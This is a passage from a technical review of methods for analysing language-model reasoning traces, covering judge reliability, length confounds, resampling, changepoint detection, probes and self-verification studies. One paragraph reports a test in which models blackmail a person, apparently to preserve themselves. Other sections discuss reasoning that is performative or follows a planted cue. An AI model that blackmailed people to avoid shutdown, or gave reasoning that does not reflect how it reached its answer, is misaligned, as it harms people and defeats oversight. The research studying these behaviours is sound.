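The students' alphas were low even though their scores were within one point of each other about nine times in ten. Nearly all the scores were near the top of the scale, so chance alone would produce close agreement. The same thing happened when the students recorded whether each step was present. They agreed 97% of the time, but kappa was only 0.14, because about 98% of their answers were "present". When almost every item gets the same label, kappa depends on a handful of cases, so the full table of counts is more informative. It also helps to seek out harder cases on which the raters might differ.

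All six raters ranked the three prompts tested by Raina and colleagues in the same order, even though their scores differed. A judge can therefore be useful for comparisons even when its absolute scores aren't trustworthy, provided it treats everything being compared alike.

### Why rare moves are hard to detect

Suppose that 2% of steps contain an objection. A judge has a sensitivity (another name for recall) of 90% and a specificity of 95%, meaning it correctly passes over 95% of the other steps. Here is what happens over 1,000 steps:

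| | Objection | No objection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the step | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Judge doesn't flag it | 2 | 931 | 933 |

Only 18 of the 67 flagged steps contain an objection, so precision is about 27%. The judge rarely errs on any one step, but steps without an objection outnumber those with one by 49 to 1, so even a low error rate produces many false flags. To reach 90% precision at the same sensitivity, the judge would need a specificity of about 99.8%.

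These errors also distort comparisons between models. If a second model objected in 4% of its steps, twice as often as this one, the judge would report 8.4% for the second model and 6.7% for this one, so a ratio of two to one would look like five to four. Errors can also create a difference where there is none. If another model also objected in 2% of its steps but used "Wait" as filler more often, and this lowered the judge's specificity to 90%, the judge would report 11.6% for that model.

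Researchers can correct the observed rate if they know how often the judge errs:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity - 1) / (sensitivity + specificity - 1).

In the example, this gives (0.067 + 0.95 - 1) / 0.85, or 2%. But the correction is sensitive to small errors in the specificity. If the specificity were really 94% instead of 95%, the same observed rate would imply a true rate of 0.8%.

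Checking the flagged steps a second time is often more practical. If a second reader, or a stricter prompt, kept 95% of the real objections and rejected 90% of the false ones, about 17 real and 5 false detections would remain, and precision would rise to 78%. (This assumes that the second check doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes, which is optimistic if the same model does both.)

Kappa also depends on how common the move is. The judge in this example has a kappa of about 0.40 when 2% of steps contain an objection, but it would have a kappa of 0.85 if half of them did. This matters for the table from Ramineni and colleagues, because they chose traces so that about 80% would have wrong answers. In the full set of traces from the same models, fewer than 10% had wrong answers. Any behaviour associated with wrong answers was therefore more common in their validation sample than in the full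 set, where the judge's labels for it are probably less precise.

Sampling this way is still a good idea, because a random sample of 200 steps would contain only about four objections. People can check a sample of the flagged steps, which gives the judge's precision, and a larger random sample of the unflagged steps, which helps estimate how many objections the judge missed. The results then need weighting to match the full set.

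Validation samples tend to be small. Ramineni and colleagues had about 100 traces, and Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, 2026) checked their judge on 100 samples. That is reasonable for their label, which records whether a model mainly tried to solve a problem or concluded that it was unsolvable, but it would be too few for a rare move. If ten of the 100 samples contained the move and the judge found nine, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from about 55% to nearly 100%.

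### Longer traces contain more of everything

Even perfect labels can make one model seem more deliberative than another only because it writes more. Suppose that two models both object once per 1,000 words on average, at random points. The chance that a trace of *L* words contains at least one objection is

1 - e^(-L/1000),

which is 26% for 300 words and 95% for 3,000. A researcher who reported the share of traces with an objection would find a difference of 69 percentage points between models that object equally often.

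The results of Ramineni and colleagues include a likely example. They ran the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B at low and medium effort. The traces averaged 24 tokens at low effort, where at least half were empty, and 86 tokens at medium effort. The share that acknowledged possible bias rose from 1.5% to 7.1%. But the medium-effort traces were 3.6 times as long, so the share would have risen to a little over 5% even if the rate per token had stayed the same. They also found no overthinking in this model, unlike in the two Qwen3 models, but a trace of 86 tokens has little room to return to the same answers more than three times.

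They did check how far length explained their main result. Among the Qwen3 traces, those labelled as overthinking averaged 885 tokens and the rest 378. Overthinking was the strongest predictor of a stereotyped answer and multiplied the odds by about 7.8. When they added the logarithm of trace length to the statistical model, the factor fell to about 2.5. Length therefore accounts for much of the association, but apparently not all.

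Adjusting for length can also remove some of the overthinking being measured, because second-guessing takes words and accounts for part of the extra length in those traces. Comparing traces of equal length shows how concentrated a behaviour is, and total counts show how much of it there is, so both are worth reporting.

### DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B compared with their counterparts

Kim and colleagues controlled for both length and difficulty. Their six models' answers to the 8,262 problems gave 49,572 traces. For each behaviour, they fitted

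Y(i,j) = Σ β(m) Model(m,i,j) + γ log(Len(i,j)) + α + μ(i) + ε(i,j).

Y is 1 if trace *j* on problem *i* contains the behaviour more than once, and 0 otherwise. Model(m,i,j) is 1 if model *m* wrote the trace, Len is the trace's length in words, α is a constant and ε is the unexplained remainder. The problem fixed effect μ(i) gives each problem its own baseline, so the analysis compares models only on the same problem. The coefficient β(m) is the difference between model *m* and a reference model in the probability that Y is 1, after adjusting for problem and trace length.

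The table gives the differences in percentage points between each reasoning model and its instruction-tuned counterpart:

| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 compared with DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B compared with Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | +34.5 | +45.9 |
| Perspective shift | +21.3 | +37.8 |
| Conflict of perspectives | +1.2 | +29.3 |
| Reconciliation | +19.1 | +34.4 |
| Asking | +18.9 | +20.0 |
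| Giving | -0.9 | -0.8 |
| Negative roles | +16.2 | +45.0 |
| Positive roles | +27.8 | +31.2 |

Kim and colleagues do not include conflict of perspectives among the increases they list for DeepSeek-R1 in their main text. Their supplement gives the difference as 1.2 points, with a 95% interval from -0.3 to 2.7, so it could easily be zero. This fits poorly with their description of reasoning as a debate between perspectives. Poor labelling is an unlikely explanation, because their judge agreed with the human rater more closely on this than on any other conversational behaviour.

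The average counts per trace, without any adjustment, help to show what is going on. The last row adds up Bales's three giving roles:

| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B | Qwen-2.5-32B | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 6.74 | 3.07 | 6.68 | 2.35 | 2.22 | 3.16 |
| Perspective shift | 3.47 | 1.09 | 5.41 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 1.84 |
| Conflict of perspectives | 3.19 | 1.50 | 5.27 | 0.97 | 1.08 | 2.25 |
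| Reconciliation | 1.97 | 0.61 | 2.52 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Giving, all roles | 58.0 | 14.6 | 60.9 | 12.3 | 12.4 | 16.2 |

DeepSeek-R1 had about twice as many conflicts per trace as DeepSeek-V3, but four times as many giving statements. If the number of giving statements roughly tracks trace length, conflicts were less frequent relative to length in DeepSeek-R1's traces than in DeepSeek-V3's. So were the other three conversational behaviours, none of which rose fourfold. In QwQ-32B, giving statements rose about fivefold, while perspective shifts, conflicts and reconciliations all rose by more.

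Some differences are far too large for length to explain. Requests for information, opinions or suggestions appeared 3.35 times per trace in DeepSeek-R1 and about 0.01 times in DeepSeek-V3. Agreement appeared 3.59 times in R1 and 0.18 in V3, and tension, which includes expressing uncertainty, appeared 3.82 times in R1 and 0.14 in V3. This is strong evidence that the two models write differently, whatever the cause.

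The asking figures also show a problem with the question-and-answer label. By that label, DeepSeek-V3's traces contained about three answered questions each, but they contained almost no asking of any kind. Much of the count is probably trial calculations, which the label also covers.

The averages for Llama-3.1-8B should also be read with caution. Its standard deviations for the first three behaviours are between 17 and 19, though the averages are only 2 or 3. A few traces must have had very high counts, perhaps because the model got stuck in a loop. Medians would have been more informative.

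### What log length may fail to remove

The regression assumes that the probability of a behaviour rises in a straight line with the logarithm of length, and that the slope is the same for all six models. But a constant rate per word doesn't produce a straight line. Kim and colleagues measured whether a behaviour appears *more than once*. If it occurs once per 1,000 words on average, the chance of that rises from 4% in 300 words to 80% in 3,000 because of length alone.

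Near 300 words, though, the curve is so flat that its slope would predict a rise of only 15 points for a tenfold increase in length, and the regression would attribute the other 61 points to the model. Near 3,000 words the curve is much steeper, and its slope would predict a rise of 103 points, which is more than the whole 76-point difference. Because the regression fits a single slope, it could attribute too much or too little of the difference to the model. This error matters most when reasoning models write much longer traces than the others do, because few traces are then similar enough in length to compare.

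A model of the counts themselves would handle this better:

log(expected count) = problem baseline + model effect + log(length).

Here, doubling a trace's length doubles the expected count, and the model effect is a difference in the rate per word. A simpler check is to sort the traces into narrow bands of length and compare the models within each band. If a difference between models disappears in both analyses, it probably came from differences in trace length.

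### Harder problems

Kim and colleagues also tested whether DeepSeek-R1's traces are more conversational when problems are harder. They measured difficulty by having Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each problem from 1 to 7 and by counting how many of the four instruction-tuned models got it wrong. The two measures had a correlation of 0.53. On both, problems where conversational behaviours appeared were harder on average than those where they didn't. The same was true of Bales's roles, except for giving opinions and giving orientation.

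These are the average counts for some of the tasks:

| Task | Rated difficulty (1–7) | Models that failed (0–4) | Question and answer | Perspective shift | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 5.47 | 2.43 | 6.53 | 7.14 | 6.57 |
| Intermediate algebra | 4.80 | 2.62 | 8.12 | 6.18 | 4.21 |
| Logical fallacies | 4.15 | 0.69 | 2.82 | 3.96 | 2.05 |
| Boolean expressions | 1.17 | 0.15 | 1.09 | 1.46 | 0.50 |
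| Logical deduction | 1.08 | 0.43 | 2.68 | 3.84 | 3.12 |

The overall trend is clear, but the kind of task also matters. Logical deduction had the lowest difficulty rating, yet its traces contained more conflict than those for logical fallacies. Algebra traces contained more questions but less conflict than those for graduate-level science.

Harder problems also tend to produce longer traces, and this comparison doesn't adjust for length. It therefore can't show whether DeepSeek-R1 deliberates more intensively on hard problems or just writes more.

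The link with difficulty is one reason to give every model the same problems. Otherwise, a model tested on graduate-level science would look more deliberative than one tested on Boolean expressions. Problem fixed effects control for some problems being harder overall, but not for a problem being hard for one model and easy for another. A weaker model may express more doubt simply because the problems are harder for it. Comparing traces only on problems that both models solved is a useful additional check, although a problem may still have been harder for one of them.

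### Extending the comparison to newer models

The frequencies above come from models released by mid-2025, and newer training may have changed how often models question or check themselves. Researchers can make the same counts for newer models that return their traces, such as DeepSeek's V4 models, but the effort setting can affect the results. In tests by Raina and colleagues, GPT-5.4 averaged about 1,700 to 3,600 hidden reasoning tokens per case, depending on the prompt. The prompt with the most hidden reasoning also ran at a higher effort setting, so part of the difference came from the setting.

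Researchers comparing old and new models should fix the effort settings in advance and use the same problems, codebook and judge for both. If the original judge is no longer available, its replacement should relabel the old traces. Otherwise, a change in the judge could look like a change in the models.

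## Testing whether a step changed the answer

Researchers use resampling to test whether a labelled step changed the answer. They generate many rollouts from just before the step and many from just after it, then compare the final answers.

In step 4 of the constructed trace, the solver notices that 32 is 8 times 4. If 30 of 50 rollouts from the end of step 3 solve the puzzle, and 49 of 50 from the end of step 4 do, the step raised the chance of success from 60% to 98%. Rollouts that start before step 4 can still contain the same idea, and some will contain nearly the same sentence, so the comparison doesn't measure success with the idea against success without it.

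### Value and advantage

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, describe this comparison with terms from reinforcement learning. Let *s* be the prompt and all the steps so far. The *value* V(s) is the probability that a rollout from that point ends in a chosen outcome. Q(s, a) is the same probability after adding step *a*. The *advantage* of the step is the difference:

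A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s).

The outcome can be the correct answer or whatever answer the original trace gave. Du and colleagues mostly use the original answer and call the result self-advantage. By this measure, a step that leads the model into a mistake has a positive advantage, because it helped produce the answer the model gave.

One of their traces, for a competition geometry problem, contains two similar self-checks. At step 220 the model suspects "an error in the problem setup" and decides to look again. At step 305 it writes, "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A." Step 220 left the probability of the final answer where it was. Step 305 raised it from about 52% to about 94%, because it uncovered a sign error in the placement of one point. The advantages are 0 and 0.42, though both steps could easily get the same label. (Step 305 is more specific,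 so a careful reader might have guessed that it mattered more.)

### A necessary step can have zero advantage

Advantage measures how much a step improves on what the model would probably have written anyway, so even a necessary step can have zero advantage. The solution in the constructed trace needs step 5, "30 - 25 + 3 = 8". But if the model always finds this sum once it has written the question in step 4, the value is 100% both before and after step 5, so the step's advantage is zero. Du and colleagues give a similar example, in which a strong model evaluates a logical expression correctly from any point in its trace.

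A little algebra makes the difference clear. Let π be the probability that the model writes step *a* at this point, and Q(s, other) the average value after any other step. Then

V(s) = π Q(s, a) + (1 - π) Q(s, other),

which rearranges to

Q(s, a) - Q(s, other) = A(s, a) / (1 - π).

Suppose the model writes the step 90% of the time and reaches the outcome in 95% of rollouts with the step and 45% of those without it. The overall rate, V, is then 90%, so the step's advantage is only 5 percentage points, although replacing the step would lower the rate from 95% to 45%, a difference of 50 points. Du and colleagues derive the relation between these two quantities but don't measure the larger one, because it is hard to decide when two differently worded steps count as the same.

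When the outcome being measured is whether the answer is correct, the probability-weighted average of the advantages of all the steps a model might write at a given point is zero. If the model nearly always checks its work at that point, starting a check will therefore show almost no advantage, however useful the habit is.

### Comparing a step with a different one

Bogdan and colleagues tried to measure the effect of replacing a sentence. They generated 100 rollouts at each sentence and compared the whole distribution of final answers with and without it, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

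importance = Σ p'(x) log [p'(x) / p(x)],

where p'(x) is the share of rollouts that give answer *x* without the sentence, and p(x) is the share with it. *Resampling importance* uses all the rollouts. *Counterfactual importance* uses only those in which the model replaced the sentence with one that had a different meaning, according to an embedding model.

Unlike advantage, KL divergence has no sign, so it can't show whether a sentence moved the model towards an answer or away from it. It also counts shifts between answers that may not matter. Suppose half the rollouts give 19 both before and after a sentence, but the share giving 20 falls from 40% to 10% and the share giving 21 rises from 10% to 40%. The divergence is 0.42 (using natural logarithms), while the advantage for 19 is zero. Counterfactual importance also becomes unreliable when the model almost always writes the same thing, since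 few rollouts then contain a different sentence.

The 20 traces in this study came from ten problems that a 14-billion-parameter model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Sentences that planned or managed uncertainty, which includes backtracking, had higher counterfactual importance than sentences that calculated or recalled facts. Self-checking sentences scored low, and sentences giving the final answer scored lowest. In an 8-billion-parameter model, planning and uncertainty management also scored higher than calculation. Planning probably scores higher because a plan often determines which calculations follow.

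In one trace, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four bits to get 20, which overlooks a leading zero. The correct answer is 19. Expected accuracy fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, when the model began converting the number to decimal instead. The arithmetic that followed was necessary, but the change of plan had already made that arithmetic likely.

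Removing a sentence once may not remove its content, because the model can write it again later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resampled repeatedly until the content no longer reappeared. They define a sentence's *resilience* as the number of interventions this took, and they measured importance using only rollouts in which the content never reappeared.

They applied this to a test scenario in which four open-weight models sometimes blackmail a person, apparently to preserve themselves. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after roughly one to four interventions, and their absence barely changed the outcome, with a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that planned the blackmail mattered more. The ordinary counterfactual measure had rated all the sentence types about equally important. These results are good evidence that the self-preservation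 sentences had little effect on the outcome, but they don't rule out self-preservation as a motive, since a motive could influence the model without appearing in the text.

Macar and colleagues also compared handwritten replacement sentences with ones the model generated at the same point in the trace. In the blackmail scenario, the handwritten sentences had no effect on the next part of the trace 24.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for the model's own. The handwritten sentences' effects on the final decision clustered near zero, whereas some of the model's own replacements eliminated blackmail entirely. When editing a trace by hand changes nothing, the reason may therefore be only that the model wouldn't have written the new text.

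### Noise across hundreds of steps

Du and colleagues used 50 rollouts at each point. The standard error of an estimated value is

√[V(1 - V) / n],

which for 50 rollouts is 7.1 percentage points at 52% and 3.4 points at 94%. The standard error of the difference is √(7.1² + 3.4²), or 7.8 points, so a rough 95% interval for the 42-point rise in the geometry trace runs from 27 to 57 points. Chance is not a plausible explanation for a jump that large.

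Smaller changes are much harder to detect. If a step has no effect and the value is 50% before and after it, the standard error of the difference is 10 percentage points. About one in twenty such steps will appear to change the value by 20 points or more, so a trace with 300 of them would produce about 15 false alarms. To detect a real change of 10 points 80% of the time, researchers would need about 392 rollouts from each of the two positions they compare.

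Changepoint detection reduces this problem by combining neighbouring points. It assumes that the value stays level for a stretch of steps and then jumps. If the value doesn't change over 25 steps, researchers can pool their rollouts and estimate it from 1,250 samples instead of 50. For a stretch in which K of N rollouts reached the outcome, the cost is

-[K log(K/N) + (N - K) log(1 - K/N)].

The PELT algorithm divides the trace to minimise the total cost plus a fixed penalty for each boundary. Without the penalty, it would add boundaries to fit random fluctuations. Du and colleagues set the penalty so that no more than 2% of simulated flat traces received a boundary.

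They call a step *consequential* if it changes the value by more than 10 points. A boundary received this label only if the change there had at least a 95% probability of exceeding 10 points and the data placed that change at a single step. Of 17,310 boundaries, 7,563 qualified.

Of the steps labelled consequential using half the rollouts, 97–99% were also consequential when tested on the other half. Only 10–36% of the steps found by comparing neighbouring points separately passed the same test.

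The method is stable, but it misses some jumps. In simulations it detected about half of 15-point jumps, three-quarters of 20-point jumps and 96% of 30-point jumps, so its counts are probably too low. It also handles gradual change badly, because when the value climbed steadily over five steps, it attributed the change to a single step 81% of the time.

### Which steps were consequential

Du and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 180 problems from six mathematics benchmarks. These models have a thinking mode, in which they write a long trace before answering. Most of the results come from runs with this mode off, when the models still write step-by-step solutions, but shorter ones. The researchers tested thinking mode only with the smallest model, on three of the benchmarks, and excluded traces longer than 600 steps.

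In the smallest model, about 2% of steps were consequential with thinking mode off and about 0.5% with it on. At these rates, a 300-step trace would contain six consequential steps or one or two. These types of step were most often consequential in that model:

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking mode off | Uncertainty management and self-checking | Giving the final answer |
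| Thinking mode on | Active computation and uncertainty management | Giving the final answer |

Bogdan and colleagues also found that uncertainty management is important. The results for self-checking differ, possibly because models with thinking mode off rarely check themselves and do so mainly when something is wrong. The studies also measure different things. One averages importance over all sentences of a type, and the other counts how many pass a threshold.

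Consequential steps were more common in solutions to harder problems. With thinking mode off, nearly all solutions to AIME problems contained at least one, while fewer solutions to GSM8K's school problems did.

The researchers also tracked the chance of a correct answer through each solution. For the smallest model, it was above 50% at every step in 24% of solutions with thinking mode off and 61% with it on. They conclude that thinking mode helps mainly because more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". That conclusion is too strong, because every rollout from the first step still includes all the reasoning that follows. A high chance of a correct answer at the start means the model reliably reaches the answer, but it may need to write out the reasoning every time.

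When the smallest model gave a wrong answer in thinking mode, it reached that answer gradually in 59% of cases and through a single large jump in 24%. Many long traces may therefore have no single step that caused the error, and an analyst who looks only for consequential steps will miss gradual changes.

### Whether a reader can spot them

If a step's importance could be predicted from its wording, a judge model could replace thousands of rollouts. To test this, Du and colleagues gave four Qwen models the problem, the target answer, the whole solution and one step, and asked them to estimate the step's advantage. They also trained versions of these models, which they call critics, on rollout data.

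The researchers scored the resulting rankings by PR-AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when consequential steps rank near the top. A random ranking scores about 0.02 here, the share of steps that are consequential. Even a perfect judge wouldn't score 1, because the labels contain sampling error. The researchers estimated this limit, the *noise ceiling*, by using half the rollouts to predict labels made from the other half.

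The best untrained judge scored 0.065 on the main test set, about a ninth of the ceiling. The critics did better, particularly on solutions with wrong answers. These are the ranges across the two test sets:

| | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained critics | 0.18–0.32 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Noise ceiling | About 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |

The critics therefore reached about half the ceiling when the answer was wrong, but only 10–20% of it when the answer was correct. Some of their success on wrong answers may be fairly trivial, because the step that gives the final answer is often consequential and easy to recognise.

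No judge had more than 32 billion parameters, so a much stronger model might do better, although larger critics scored hardly any better than smaller ones. For now, using a judge to identify turning points isn't a good substitute for resampling, especially when the answer was correct.

### When a cue settles the answer

Du and colleagues also used resampling to study what happens when the prompt suggests an answer. They chose 100 online posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly and readers most clearly agreed that they had. The smallest model judged each post in thinking mode, once as written and once with the added claim that an expert thought the author was not in the wrong.

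The model agreed with the expert's view on 37 posts without the cue and on 95 with it. The share of traces with at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the cue to 15% with it. The share also fell sharply for the 37 posts where the model would have given the same answer anyway, so changed answers can't explain the whole drop.

One post came from someone who had insulted a persistent colleague. In the trace with the cue, the model goes back and forth over the author's intentions, then mentions the expert near the end and sides with the author. The probability of that answer was close to 100% from the start, so neither the weighing of arguments nor the mention of the expert changed it, even though the trace reads as though the expert's opinion settled a difficult question.

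The drop to 15% is partly a consequence of how advantage works, since no later step can raise an answer's probability much if a cue has already made that answer almost certain. The experiment still shows that the apparent deliberation had little influence, which a test that only looks for a mention of the cue can't show. The experiment used one small model and one trace per prompt, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models.

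Some further evidence comes from outside mathematics. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026), researchers removed parts of three models' traces in a board game and ran the models again. The cuts changed which moves the models chose, but removing the passages about positions many moves ahead made little difference. Resampling results for large reasoning models on ordinary tasks are still scarce.

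### Checking after a first answer

Reasoning models often reach an answer and then keep going. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks. They used a language model to find each point where a trace proposed an answer, and people judged 94% of a sample of these extractions correct.

Over 90% of the reflections between one proposed answer and the next left the answer unchanged, either repeating the same wrong answer or confirming a correct one. Usually, less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

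The 2% figure makes checking sound less useful than it is, because it is a share of all reflections, and most reflections follow an answer that was already correct. If a model's first answers are right 80% of the time and reflection raises this to 83%, reflection has corrected at least 15% of the mistakes.

Reflective traces can also help in training. Kang and colleagues trained two models on traces that stopped after the first proposed answer or continued to the sixth, keeping the total number of training tokens equal. The longer traces improved final accuracy by an average of 4.05 points, of which 3.75 came from more accurate first answers.

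Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, also studied checks made before the first answer. In four models, reflection often took up a third or more of the steps, and between 85% and 95% of the checks confirmed the earlier result. The share of reflection was highest on MATH-500, which is easier than AIME. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, found more conversational behaviour on harder problems, but they did not adjust for length.

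The researchers then tried preventing the checks. Whenever a small classifier detected one, they inserted a sentence stating that the result needed no further checking. This reduced average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points in the three models tested, and accuracy fell in 14 of the 15 model-benchmark combinations. The most likely explanation is that some of the suppressed checks would have caught mistakes, although the inserted sentence itself may have been disruptive.

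Suppressing only the checks that resembled unnecessary ones from earlier traces worked better. Average accuracy rose by about half a point in two models and fell by 0.9 points in the third, while traces became roughly 8–9% shorter. (The paper credits this selective method with savings of up to 20.3%, but in its table that figure belongs to suppressing every check. The selective method's largest saving was 16.8%.)

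In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025, a different group from the one that developed LOT) found that DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers by checking after it had answered, and all five corrections were to formatting. QwQ corrected none and changed three correct answers to wrong ones. Most of these checks repeated the earlier reasoning without looking for the cause of a possible error.

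Chen and colleagues then took 62 failures, cut each trace after the wrong answer, and prompted the model to diagnose the cause, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy. It corrected 43 of them. This suggests that the models could often have found their mistakes, but the prompt also implied that there was an error by asking for its cause. The researchers don't report how many failures the model would have corrected if simply asked to try again, or how many correct answers the same prompt would have made wrong. A newer model, MiniMax-M2, monitored itself more effectively.

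### A check that passes can still be a check

A good check of a correct answer should confirm it, so confirmation alone doesn't show that a check was empty. A check was real if its result would have been different had the answer been wrong.

Software agents run commands and see the results, so the output of a check can provide evidence. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) sorts these checks into those that expose an error, those that support a pass and those that produce no usable result. A test that runs and gives the expected output counts as support even if it covers only part of the task. A written check in a reasoning trace usually has no outside result, so the best test is to plant an error.

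In the constructed trace, an experimenter could replace steps 5 and 6 with "30 + 30 - 25 - 3 = 32", which is correct arithmetic but uses 30 twice. The model would then continue from "Check that each number is used once." If it still wrote "Yes" nearly every time, the check would not be testing whether a number was reused. If it usually identified the repeated 30, the check in the original trace was probably real, even though its advantage there was zero.

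In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) changed numbers in the reasoning before a self-check, left the check itself correct, and asked the model for its answer. In one example the model followed the check and recovered the right answer, but in another it ignored the check and gave a wrong one.

They also scored individual steps by slightly altering their numbers:

score = ½ (|N| + |S|).

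N is the resulting change in the probability of the model's original answer when the earlier steps are intact, and S is the change when those steps also contain altered numbers. A step can therefore score highly because the original answer depends on it or because it can lead to that answer even when the earlier reasoning is unreliable. Zhao and colleagues call steps that score 0.005 or less decorative. On the MATH benchmark, these made up about 35% of the steps in Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60% in Qwen3.6-35B.

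That name is too strong for many of these steps. The researchers measured the probabilities by making the model answer immediately after the step. An early step may score close to zero because the model can't answer yet with or without it, even if the rest of the solution depends on it. Large changes in these probabilities can also mislead. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) suggests that a jump may mark the moment when the answer becomes fixed, even though the earlier text was already enough for the model to reach that answer.

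Removing steps gives more convincing evidence of redundancy. Zhao and colleagues found that a 120-billion-parameter model kept most of its accuracy when they removed the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but its accuracy fell quickly when they removed the highest-scoring steps.

The result also depends on the kind of error planted. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents flagged 91% of explicit tool errors but only 59% of wrong values that looked plausible. A check that catches obvious mistakes may therefore miss the subtle ones that cause most real failures. Models may also treat text they didn't write differently, so the best errors to plant are ones the same model made in other rollouts.

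### A procedure and its cost

Resampling requires a model that can continue from an edited trace, which in practice usually means an open-weight one. A reasonable procedure for one trace is:

1. Choose a problem the model solves some of the time. If it always gives the same answer, the test can detect very little.
2. Decide whether the outcome is the correct answer or the original answer, and set the smallest change that matters, such as 10 points.
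3. Generate 50 rollouts from the start and from the end of each step, with the settings that produced the original trace. Record any that hit the token limit separately.
4. Use changepoint detection to find jumps, then repeat the rollouts around each one to confirm it.
5. For a labelled check or objection that had no effect, look at what the model writes in its place. If it keeps producing the same content, use only the rollouts in which that content stays absent.
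6. Plant errors to find out whether a check that passed could have failed.

Running 50 rollouts at each point in a 300-step trace takes about 15,000 rollouts. The traces that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 4,208 tokens over 144 sentences, or 29 tokens per sentence. At that rate, a 300-step trace would have about 8,750 tokens. Each rollout generates half the trace on average, so the total is about 66 million tokens. The total would be higher with longer steps. Qwen3-8B's traces on the 2024 AIME problems averaged 14,605 tokens in the study by Long and colleagues, and a 300-step trace of that length would need about 110 million. At an illustrative price of $1 per million output tokens, one trace would cost $66 to $110, and a hundred would cost $6,600 to $11,000.

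Testing every tenth step first takes 31 points and 1,550 rollouts. If the value changes in three of the gaps, testing the steps inside those gaps takes another 27 points and 1,350 rollouts. For the shorter trace, the total is about 13 million tokens, a fifth of what testing every step would use. This method would miss a rise and fall in the value within a single gap.

To test one check near the middle of the shorter trace, an analyst could run 400 rollouts that start before it and 400 that start after it, using about 3.5 million tokens in total. Planting an error takes fewer tokens, because each rollout can stop as soon as the model accepts or rejects the result. At 300 tokens each, 200 rollouts use 60,000 tokens.

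## Comparing the written reasoning with the model's internal state

If 49 of 50 rollouts from step 10 of a trace end in option B, the model may have already settled on B by that step, or it may still need the later steps to work out the answer. To tell which, researchers have to check which answer the model internally favours at step 10. If it has already settled on B but the text goes on weighing the options, that text is *performative reasoning*.

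### Three ways to read an unfinished trace

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. Researchers train it on activations from many traces to predict each trace's final answer before the trace is finished. A probe can detect information that never appears in the text, but it picks up anything that helps its prediction, whether or not the model uses that information. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), probes could detect the carries in a calculation, but the answer the model would have given if asked partway through kept changing and usually settled on the correct value only near the end.

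A probe can also detect the word a model is about to write rather than the answer it has decided on. Just before a model names a candidate answer, its activations must contain the information needed to write that name. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained probes on a small model's activations at the token before it named a wrong candidate. The probes identified the candidate about to appear 96.6% of the time but the eventual answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. But when Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice exam questions in thinking mode, the final answer was easier to decode than the option it would name next, even before the trace had mentioned any option.

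The second method is a *forced answer*. Researchers cut the trace short, add words such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and record what the model writes or the probability it gives each option. This needs no training and measures the model's own preference. But the model has to answer even if it doesn't have one, and it may never have met this situation in training.

*Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (Mo, Zhao and Geng, 2026) tested how much a model's answer partway through a trace depends on the wording of the request. In the first tenth of a trace, two ways of asking for the answer gave different results 54% of the time, compared with 16% in the final third. Repeating the same question does little to show whether the model has settled on an answer. On one problem, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 37 ten times in a row and later reached the correct answer, 46. In 736 of its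 1,500 traces, the model gave the same forced answer three times in a row and then abandoned it.

Finally, a judge model can read the text so far and predict the answer. This works on any model that returns its trace, but the judge can't detect a preference that the text doesn't express. Depending on its instructions, the judge may also solve the problem itself and predict the answer without any evidence from the trace, or be so cautious that it misses a leaning another reader would notice.

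### Easy and hard questions

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used all three methods on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They compared results on two multiple-choice benchmarks with four options per question. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions that need several steps of reasoning. They told their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, not to solve the question and to return "N/A" if the text did not clearly favor an answer.

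On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer predicted the model's final choice well from the start of the trace, and the judge reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began with low accuracy and improved gradually.

The type of probe made a large difference. A standard linear probe reads one token's activations at a time, and it predicted DeepSeek-R1's answers on MMLU-Redux with 31.85% accuracy, barely above chance. An *attention probe* reads every token so far and learns which ones to weight heavily. In simplified form, it computes

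scores = W Σ a(t) h(t), with a(t) = exp(q · h(t)) / Σ exp(q · h(s)),

where h(t) is the activation at token *t*, the weights a(t) add up to 1, and training sets q and W. The result is a score for each of the four options. This probe reached 87.98%.

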